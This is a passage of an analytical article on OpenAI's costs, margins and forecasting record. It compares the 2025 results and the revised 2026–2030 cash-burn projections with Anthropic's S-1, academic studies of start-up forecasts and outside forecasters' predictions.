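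OpenAI probably recorded some of its inference spending as research and development. The Azure documents that Zitron obtained in 2025 show $8.67 billion of inference by September, but Microsoft's charges for cost of revenue and for sales and marketing came to only $6.57 billion for the whole year. If the Azure figures are what Microsoft charged, OpenAI must have recorded at least $2.1 billion of inference as research. This is plausible, because researchers also run finished models, for example to test them or to generate training data. It could also explain the mismatch in the first half of the year, when Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* puts inference on Azure at $5.02 billion, twice the reported cost of revenue.

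Most of the computing cost for free users is probably included in cost of revenue, and a smaller part in sales and marketing. With PitchBook's estimate, paying and free users together cost $7.4 billion, almost exactly the cost of revenue in the accounts. But that leaves no room for Microsoft's revenue share, so at least one of these figures or assumptions is wrong.

### Training, staff and the smaller costs

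In mid-2025 OpenAI raised its forecast for training costs by more than a quarter. In autumn 2024 it had not expected to spend $10 billion a year on training until 2026. Total research and development costs nearly doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second, when they reached about $12.5 billion.

It is unclear whether OpenAI kept to the higher training budget. Microsoft charged it $10.59 billion for research and development, but some of this was probably for experiments rather than training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. If the split was the same in 2025, about $7.9 billion of Microsoft's charge was for training. OpenAI also used other suppliers, so its total training spending could be above or below the $9 billion budget.

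OpenAI forecast that its staff costs would rise from $700 million in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder. The actual cost in cash was probably lower. Sevilla and colleagues estimated average pay at $310,000, based on salaries in visa applications, and added 40 per cent for benefits. They put the number of employees at 3,000 in mid-2025 and 4,000 at the end of the year. At that rate, an average of 3,000 to 3,500 employees over the year would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion, excluding cash bonuses.

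The forecast left out pay in shares, however, which at about $6 billion was three times the entire forecast for staff.

Data costs are too small to matter much here. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* puts them at $500 million for 2024, and PC Gamer reports that OpenAI expected them to fall to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. Even if data still cost $500 million in 2025, that would have been only 1.5 per cent of total costs.

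OpenAI may have made a much larger misjudgement in sales and marketing. These costs were about $3.7 billion in the second half of 2025, nearly twice as much as in the first half, but without a published forecast it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI had planned the increase.

### Does OpenAI lose money on its customers?

The leaked cost figures also restarted an argument about whether OpenAI's business can ever be profitable. Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, argued that the figures refute the main claim behind Zitron's case for an AI bubble, that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. Enough growth can eventually cover a large fixed cost such as training, but only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them; if they pay less, growth increases the losses.

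On a podcast in November 2025, Zitron put OpenAI's inference costs alone at two to three times its revenue. For 2025, that would be $26 billion to $39 billion. But OpenAI's total costs, including training and staff, were $34 billion, and Microsoft charged it $17.2 billion for everything it supplied. Zitron was wrong regardless of where the accounts record the cost of serving free users.

Lovely slightly overstated his case when he wrote that the data shows "definitively" that OpenAI makes far more from ChatGPT than it costs to serve. The published figures don't separate ChatGPT from other products, and the 43 per cent margin he relied on may leave out some of the computing for free users. His main point still holds, because even at the adjusted margin of 33 per cent, revenue exceeded the cost of running the models by $4.3 billion.

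Zitron reportedly replied that training costs should count towards gross margin. Some commenters on Obsolete defended this view, arguing that customers would leave for a competitor if OpenAI stopped training new models. Subtracting all research and development costs as well gives a margin of −104 per cent for 2025, compared with −183 per cent for 2024. These negative margins are a good reason to doubt that OpenAI will become profitable soon, but they don't support the earlier claim, because adding a subscriber doesn't increase the cost of training a model.

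Another commenter raised a more serious objection, that Lovely had ignored sales and marketing. Subtracting it along with cost of revenue leaves almost nothing in either year, in billions of dollars:

2024: 3.70 − 2.65 − 1.11 = −0.06

2025: 13.07 − 7.50 − 5.73 = −0.16

Some of this spending attracts customers who will keep paying for years, so charging it all to one year is harsh. But PitchBook reports that 41 per cent of subscribers leave within a year, and OpenAI has to replace them before it can grow. Lovely showed that OpenAI makes money running its models, but this doesn't establish that it makes money on its customers after the cost of attracting them.

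Sevilla and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI, tested the economics of a single generation of models. They counted all of OpenAI's revenue between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and estimated the costs of running the business over the same period:

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference, for paying and free users | 4 |
| Staff | 1 |
| Sales and marketing, without free users' computing | 0.5 |
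| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |

Epoch AI estimates a gross margin of about 30 per cent, with a likely range of 25 to 45 per cent. After the other costs in the table, OpenAI roughly broke even, and Microsoft's 20 per cent share of revenue would have pushed it into a loss. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI, but OpenAI did not review the analysis.

The estimate is consistent with Lovely's claim that OpenAI earned more from its models than it spent running them. He cites it as independent support, but it isn't fully independent, because Sevilla and colleagues calculated the inference cost from the reported 33 per cent margin.

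Their figure for sales and marketing is the most doubtful. They assumed that most of the reported spending was computing for free users, which they had already counted under inference. The audited costs come to about $2.6 billion for these four months if they are spread evenly over the second half of 2025. If little of that was computing, OpenAI lost up to $2 billion on this generation before any research costs, and the objection to Lovely's argument is right.

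The estimate also gives some support to the view attributed to Zitron, that training is a continuing cost of staying in business. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, close to the $4.5 billion implied by its average spending in the first half of 2025. GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it then made only about $2 billion of gross profit in four months. At that rate, earning back the $5 billion would have taken ten months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

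## How does this record compare with those of other companies?

OpenAI predicted its 2025 revenue more accurately than young companies usually do, and much more accurately than outside forecasters did. Its spending forecasts are harder to judge because there is less to compare them with.

### OpenAI's forecast for 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI told potential investors to expect $3.7 billion of revenue for that year, which matches the audited statements. Eight months were already over, but the forecast still depended on growth. Revenue was about $300 million in August, and four more months at that level would have brought in only $1.2 billion. By December monthly revenue was about $460 million. If it rose steadily in between, the last four months brought in about $1.6 billion, more than two-fifths of the year's total. The published forecast is rounded to the nearest $100 million, so OpenAI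 may have misjudged revenue for those four months by about 3 per cent.

OpenAI's forecast of the total was right even though a planned price rise did not happen. According to Ma, the documents showed ChatGPT's monthly price rising from $20 to $22 by the end of 2024, but with about 10 million subscribers, the increase would have added only $20 million a month.

OpenAI also expected a loss of about $5 billion, excluding stock compensation. The audited losses that Zitron published for 2024 all include stock compensation, so none of them is a fair test of that forecast.

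| Audited result for 2024 | $ billion | Difference from $5 billion, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 8.78 | +76 |
| Net loss | 8.84 | +77 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | +2 |

A valid comparison requires subtracting the year's stock-based compensation from the operating loss, but Zitron's article doesn't give the amount of that compensation. If it was $3.8 billion, the forecast was almost exactly right. If it was $3 billion, the adjusted loss was 16 per cent higher than forecast, and if it was $4.5 billion, the adjusted loss was 14 per cent lower. All three amounts are plausible, given that stock-based compensation was $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Even a perfect match would be fairly weak evidence of forecasting skill, because OpenAI had already incurred most of the year's costs by September.

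### How accurate are private companies' forecasts?

Private companies rarely publish accounts, so researchers can seldom check their forecasts. *Biases in multi-year management financial forecasts* (Armstrong, Dávila and colleagues, 2007) examines managers' forecasts of revenue, expenses and profits, one to five years ahead, at US companies financed by venture capital. It tests whether the bias depended on how far ahead the managers were forecasting and on what kind of assets the company had.

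In their one-year forecasts, the managers were slightly too pessimistic about revenue and slightly too optimistic about expenses, so their companies tended to sell more and, presumably, spend more than planned. Their five-year forecasts had huge biases in the opposite direction. OpenAI's early 2025 forecast fits the one-year pattern, because revenue was 3 per cent higher than forecast and implied cash payments were about 7 per cent higher.

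Armstrong and colleagues also found larger biases at companies whose assets were intangible or hard to verify. OpenAI's main assets are its models and its researchers' knowledge, and it rents most of its computing, so on this finding alone its forecasts should have been more biased than average. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that part of the bias was strategic. IESE Insight, a publication of the business school where Dávila taught, summarises the study as showing that companies often bias their forecasts.

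A newer study found the opposite bias in revenue forecasts. Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues, in *The sandwich game*, looked at the forecasts that entrepreneurs gave to their investors. On average, these were about 22 per cent higher than the revenue the companies actually had in the following year, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How investors and entrepreneurs can successfully play the forecasting game*. A company that forecast $122 and sold $100 would have this forecast error:

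(100 − 122) ÷ 122 × 100 = −18 per cent

OpenAI's autumn 2024 forecast had an error of +13 per cent, which is smaller and in the other direction.

Collewaert and colleagues expected entrepreneurs to exaggerate somewhat to keep their investors on board. They found that founders who ran their own companies exaggerated less than chief executives hired from outside. Founders are the closer comparison for OpenAI because Altman co-founded it.

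The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because a few failures can greatly raise an average. Suppose nine out of ten companies forecast their revenue perfectly, and the tenth forecasts $3.2 million but sells only $1 million. The tenth forecast is 220 per cent too high, so the average error is 22 per cent, although the typical company made no error.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is OpenAI's most similar competitor. Its S-1 became public in October 2026, shortly before it listed its shares, so its 2025 results are better documented than OpenAI's. Most of the Anthropic figures in this table come from Reuters' reading of an earlier draft of the S-1, as summarised in *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026).

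| 2025, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 | 4.59 |
| Revenue as a multiple of 2024 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 | 8.06 |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue, $ | 1.60 | 1.76 |
| Revaluation charge | 41.55 | about 34 |
| Net loss | 60.35 | 42 |

Anthropic also had a huge revaluation charge, so OpenAI's enormous net loss is not unusual for a fast-growing AI company.

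In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's operating loss was a better guide to its cash burn than OpenAI's was. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations used $1.5 billion of cash and that its operating loss was $2.1 billion. The cash used was about 70 per cent of the loss, while OpenAI's reported cash burn was only about a third of its operating loss. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts the cash used in the first nine months at $2 billion. The Anthropic cash figures leave out equipment purchases, so they may understate its cash burn.

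The S-1 coverage doesn't show how well Anthropic had predicted its 2025 results. Nolan, Dina and Sacra compare the results with earlier periods, not with what Anthropic had told investors to expect. We therefore can't use the coverage to rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's forecasts for that year.

In one later forecast that can be checked, Anthropic told investors that its annualised revenue would exceed $50 billion by the end of July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Sacra puts it at $65 billion that month, 30 per cent higher. That is a large error for a forecast made about two months ahead, but the $50 billion was a minimum. Annualised revenue was already $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic was also about to list its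 shares, and missing a target then would have been embarrassing, so it probably chose a number it was almost certain to beat.

Futurum Group also warned that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report net revenue. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud marketplace that keeps $20, gross revenue is $100, with the $20 counted as a cost, and net revenue is $80. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan, so the difference could be substantial. This matters when comparing Anthropic's sales with OpenAI's, but it wouldn't distort a forecast error as long as the forecast and the result used the same method.

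### Did outsiders do better?

Outside forecasters greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue growth in 2025. The largest test was a survey of 421 respondents, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and is described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025). One question asked respondents to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

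In February 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). The median was $18.2 billion, and the middle half of the forecast ran from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. Only nine people took part, so this is much weaker evidence than the survey.

OpenAI's own forecasts were for recognised revenue, so they need converting before anyone can compare them with these. If revenue rises in a straight line, the year's total is the midpoint between annualised revenue at the start and at the end. OpenAI started 2025 at about $5.5 billion, so its autumn 2024 forecast of $11.6 billion implies this for the end of the year, in billions of dollars:

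2 × 11.6 − 5.5 = 17.7

| Forecast | Companies covered | Annualised revenue at end of 2025, $ billion | Actual, $ billion | Forecast error, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2024 (implied) | OpenAI | 17.7 | 21.4 | +21 |
| Survey, November 2024 to January 2025 | all three | 16 | 30.4 | +90 |
| OpenAI, early 2025 (implied) | OpenAI | 19.9 | 21.4 | +8 |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | all three | 18.2 | 30.4 | +67 |

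The implied figures are rough. If OpenAI expected growth to speed up during the year, it expected to end 2025 with higher annualised revenue than the table shows.

The outsiders also had a harder task, because they had to predict Anthropic's roughly tenfold growth as well. But that doesn't excuse the survey's median, which was lower than OpenAI's actual annualised revenue alone. It was even lower than the $17.7 billion implied by OpenAI's autumn forecast, which newspapers had reported two months before the survey opened. Most respondents would have done better by believing the company, though they had some reason not to, since companies often exaggerate when they are raising money.

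Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Epoch AI considers several explanations for why the forecasts were too low. The main one is that revenue grew 4.8-fold, far faster than most people thought likely. The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but tripling even the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Some may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, but only two of the 33 who explained their answers clearly did so.

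### Were OpenAI's errors small?

OpenAI's revenue errors were small for a company growing this fast. When sales more than triple in a year, a slight error in timing changes the total a lot. Revenue that grows steadily by a factor of 3.5 a year rises by about 11 per cent every month. The autumn 2024 forecast was 13 per cent too low, which is equivalent to OpenAI reaching each level of sales about five weeks earlier than expected. For a company growing by 10 per cent a year, the same five weeks would produce an error of only about 1 per cent.

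OpenAI also had a forecasting advantage over the companies in the academic studies, many of which were probably much smaller. A start-up with 20 customers who all pay the same amount loses 5 per cent of its revenue when one leaves. OpenAI had millions of subscribers, so any one customer's decision hardly affected its total revenue. The accuracy of its forecasts is therefore somewhat less impressive than a direct comparison with start-ups suggests.

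The direction of OpenAI's forecast errors is less informative than their size. Companies whose sales more than triple have usually done better than they expected, even if companies in general forecast too high. OpenAI's forecasts are studied so closely because ChatGPT succeeded, so the fact that they were too low is not good evidence that OpenAI is unusually cautious.

The errors of up to 14 per cent in forecast cash burn seem fairly ordinary, but neither study includes a direct benchmark for them. Both studies cover many companies, while OpenAI's 2025 record covers only one company for one year, so its good result could be luck.

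The public also knows only the forecasts that someone chose to disclose. Any unpublished forecast of the 2025 operating loss could have been much less accurate than the revenue forecasts.

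## Have the forecasts for later years held up?

OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 and later have changed far more than its forecasts for 2025 did. It is selling more than it expected but also burning cash much faster. By December 2026 it expected to burn $45 billion that year, more than five times what it had forecast in early 2025.

### How the cash forecasts changed

The table shows cash burn from three rounds of forecasts, in billions of dollars. The figures come from The Decoder, which took them from The Information's reporting. A minus sign means OpenAI expected to generate cash.

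| Year | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 | February 2026 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8 | 17 | 25 | +17 |
| 2027 | 20 | 35 | 57 | +37 |
| 2028 | 11 | 47 | 85 | +74 |
| 2029 | −12 | 8 | 51 | +63 |
| 2030 | −41 | −38 | −39 | +2 |

OpenAI's early forecast for 2025 differed from the result by only about $1 billion. For 2026 to 2028, the revisions roughly doubled in size for each successive forecast year. The 2029 forecast changed from a surplus to a large cash burn, so OpenAI expected to start generating cash a year later than it had previously forecast.

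The forecast for 2030 hardly moved, which is odd because it should be the least certain of the five. OpenAI may have expected higher revenue by then to pay for the extra spending. Or the 2030 figure may always have been more of a goal than a prediction, with only the expected cost of reaching it changing.

OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, before counting any revenue. The Decoder also describes this sum as the company's cumulative cash burn, but the net burn in the February column adds up to $179 billion for the five years.

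The newest figures are from 1 December, when The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to burn roughly 80 per cent more cash in 2026 than forecast. That forecast must be the $25 billion from February, since 80 per cent more than that is exactly $45 billion.

OpenAI made its February 2026 forecast at about the same point in the year as its early 2025 forecast, so the two can be compared fairly. The errors for 2026 are accurate only if the company's December estimates turn out to be right.

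| Forecast made early in the year | Revenue error, per cent | Cash burn error, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| For 2025 | +3 | +14 |
| For 2026 | +17 | +80 |

### The $278 billion projection

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for equipment and buildings, so a negative figure is essentially cash burn. The number comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan notes that it was an improvement on the company's May projection of about $305 billion.

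It was an improvement only on May. Adding up the yearly forecasts from the earlier rounds gives this history:

| Forecast | Net cash burn, 2026 to 2030, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −14 |
| Mid-2025 | 69 |
| February 2026 | 179 |
| May 2026 | about 305 |
| July 2026 | 278 |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected these five years to bring in a total of $14 billion, but by July 2026 it expected them to use up $278 billion. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the $278 billion may exclude any year with a surplus. Excluding such years from the February forecast as well would make its total $218 billion, still well below the July figure.

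OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet in December, according to a source quoted by Forlini. If all of that is cash, it would cover the $40 billion the company now expects to burn in 2027 and the $85 billion it forecast in February for 2028, leaving $5 billion.

### Revenue in 2026

OpenAI's earlier revenue forecasts for 2026 look too low, as its forecasts for 2025 were. In autumn 2024 it expected $25.6 billion, according to The Decoder. In mid-2025 it forecast $30 billion, and it kept that figure in its February 2026 update. July's presentation gave roughly $36 billion, and the latest estimate is $35 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). If the latest estimate is right, 2026 revenue will be 37 per cent above the autumn 2024 forecast, compared with 13 per cent for 2025.

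These are the results so far. The losses are adjusted operating losses, which leave out stock-based compensation. The first-quarter loss is an estimate based on the margin PitchBook reported.

| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Adjusted operating loss, $ billion | Loss per dollar of revenue, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | about 7.0 | 1.22 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 10.1 | 1.50 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 10.9 | 1.09 |
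| Total | 22.4 | about 28 | 1.25 |

Halfway through 2025, OpenAI looked likely to miss its revenue forecasts. First-half revenue was $12.4 billion, and doubling that gives $24.8 billion, less than even the autumn 2024 forecast. In the third quarter, however, revenue rose nearly 50 per cent from the previous quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes this to demand for newer models and business products, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) adds that OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively.

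OpenAI needs $12.6 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter to reach the December estimate of $35 billion for 2026. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, or $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI needs almost no further growth to reach that estimate. It has probably already passed the $30 billion that it forecast in February.

### What was the $20 billion cut?

In October 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than people had thought. They were referring to annualised revenue for September, which was revised to about $50 billion from the $70 billion reported earlier. OpenAI had not cut its forecast of 2026 revenue.

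The two numbers describe the same sales under different accounting methods, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Anthropic reports gross revenue from sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on factors such as which company controls the customer relationship. Investors wanted a figure comparable to Anthropic's, so OpenAI gave them $70 billion, calculated using Anthropic's method.

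Mills relies on unnamed sources, but the quarterly results support the explanation. An annualised rate of $50 billion means revenue of about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $5.8 billion of third-quarter revenue for July and August, or $2.9 billion a month. That is a plausible rise from the second quarter's average of $2.2 billion a month. A $70 billion rate would mean $5.8 billion in September, leaving July and August each below the second quarter's monthly average. So the $70 billion figure can't be right under OpenAI's own accounting method.

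The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) and the AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, correctly describe the gap as one in annualised revenue. But Wilkins (2026), in *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink*, presented it as a $20 billion shortfall against OpenAI's revenue expectations for 2026 and as evidence of weak demand for AI. A shortfall that size would mean OpenAI had expected $70 billion for the year, but its July presentation showed about half that.

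Рождественская (2026), writing in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, described the $50 billion as the first nine months' results extended to a full year. But those nine months brought in $22.4 billion, and a full year at that rate would bring in only about $30 billion.

OpenAI is partly to blame. Wilkins notes that it was slow to correct the $70 billion figure after newspapers published it, and a figure calculated using a competitor's accounting method should be clearly labeled.

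### The slowdown in autumn 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20 per cent below what the company had expected internally, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Forlini. The Journal attributed the shortfall partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the company's latest model.

If $50 billion was 20 per cent too low, OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion, a 25 per cent rise in two months. One more month of growth at that rate would have brought annualised revenue to $70 billion by the end of December. This may explain why Рождественская, citing Bloomberg, wrote that OpenAI still expected to reach $70 billion. The company could well have had a year-end target of $70 billion on its own accounting method, separate from the September figure that caused the confusion. If so, annualised revenue would now need to grow by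 40 per cent in a month to reach that target.

Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, since growth was also slow in the second quarter of 2026 and then recovered. OpenAI also declined to tell Fortune how it calculates annualised revenue. But its forecast for 2027 leaves little room for a pause. In February it expected about $62 billion of revenue in 2027, and by December it expected about $105 billion, a figure that it has also given to investors while trying to complete a $20 billion funding round. If annualised revenue starts 2027 at $50 billion and rises in a straight line, it has to end the year at this level, in billions of dollars:

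2 × 105 − 50 = 160

Annualised revenue would have to more than triple within the year. It nearly quadrupled in 2025, but from only $5.5 billion. The February forecast would have required it to reach only $74 billion.

### The $14 billion loss

In early 2026, PC Gamer presented the October 2024 forecast of a $14 billion loss in 2026 as new. Several other figures in the article show that the forecast is old, including total losses of $44 billion through 2028 and revenue of $100 billion in 2029. The article also says OpenAI burned only $340 million in the first half of its most recent financial year. That can't be the first half of 2025, when the company burned $2.5 billion.

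Readers who mistook the $14 billion loss forecast for a current one would have expected a far smaller loss than OpenAI did. By February 2026, the company was forecasting a cash burn of $25 billion for the year, and its cash burn is usually smaller than its operating loss.

The old forecast for 2026 was much too low. Both the forecast and the adjusted operating loss exclude stock-based compensation, so they are roughly comparable. The adjusted loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $28 billion, already twice the forecast for the whole year. If the fourth quarter is like the third, the full-year loss will be about $39 billion, or about 180 per cent above the forecast.

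### Forecast error or changed plan?

A forecast is based on a particular plan, and OpenAI has changed its plans several times. Suppose Tern, the invented translation company, forecasts a cash burn of $20 million for next year and then burns $35 million. If computing was more expensive than Tern expected, the forecast was wrong. But if Tern decided in the spring to build a second app for $15 million, the forecast may have been accurate for the old plan.

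Most of the increase in OpenAI's forecast cash burn seems to come from changed plans. In autumn 2024 it expected to spend about $10 billion on training models in 2026. By February 2026 it planned to spend $32 billion, more than its forecast revenue for the year. The 2026 loss is likely to exceed the old $14 billion forecast by slightly more than this $22 billion increase. OpenAI largely chooses how much to spend on training, although pressure from competitors limits that choice.

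OpenAI's total planned spending on computing has fallen and then risen. The company said at one point that it had committed to more than $1.4 trillion of infrastructure over an unspecified number of years, and in February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, according to Ghaffary. The figure in July's presentation was about $856 billion. Stan warns that this figure covers "infrastructure" as well as computing, so part of the 43 per cent increase since February may come from a difference in definition. Partners finance much of the construction, which keeps some of the cost out of OpenAI's cash burn.

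Part of the increase does come from forecasting errors. OpenAI had aimed for a gross margin of 70 per cent by 2029, but after missing its margin target for 2025 it lowered its forecast to between 52 and 67 per cent for the following years. Even the new range may be too optimistic, because the reported margin for the first quarter of 2026 was only 39 per cent, though it is unclear whether that figure and the forecasts use the same definition.

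The difference between a forecasting error and a changed plan matters less to investors than to someone judging OpenAI's skill at forecasting, because investors have to supply the money either way. A company can also excuse almost any overrun as a change of plan. When the plan keeps changing in the same direction, investors should expect the next forecast to be too low as well, even if its numbers follow correctly from the current plan.

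Adding forecast revenue to forecast cash burn gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI expected to pay out, in billions of dollars:

| Year and forecast | Revenue | Cash burn | Implied payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, mid-2025 | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| 2026, February 2026 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| 2026, December 2026 | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| 2027, mid-2025 | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| 2027, February 2026 | 62 | 57 | 119 |
| 2027, December 2026 | 105 | 40 | 145 |

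Between February and December, the payments implied by OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 rose by $51 billion. Its expected cash burn over the two years rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion because it also added $48 billion to its revenue forecasts, nearly all of it for 2027. The cash forecasts alone therefore suggest that OpenAI only moved some spending forward from 2027 to 2026. If 2027 revenue is only the $62 billion forecast in February and payments are still $145 billion, OpenAI will burn $83 billion that year, about twice its current forecast. It could probably avoid some of those payments, since lower sales would also mean less computing for customers.
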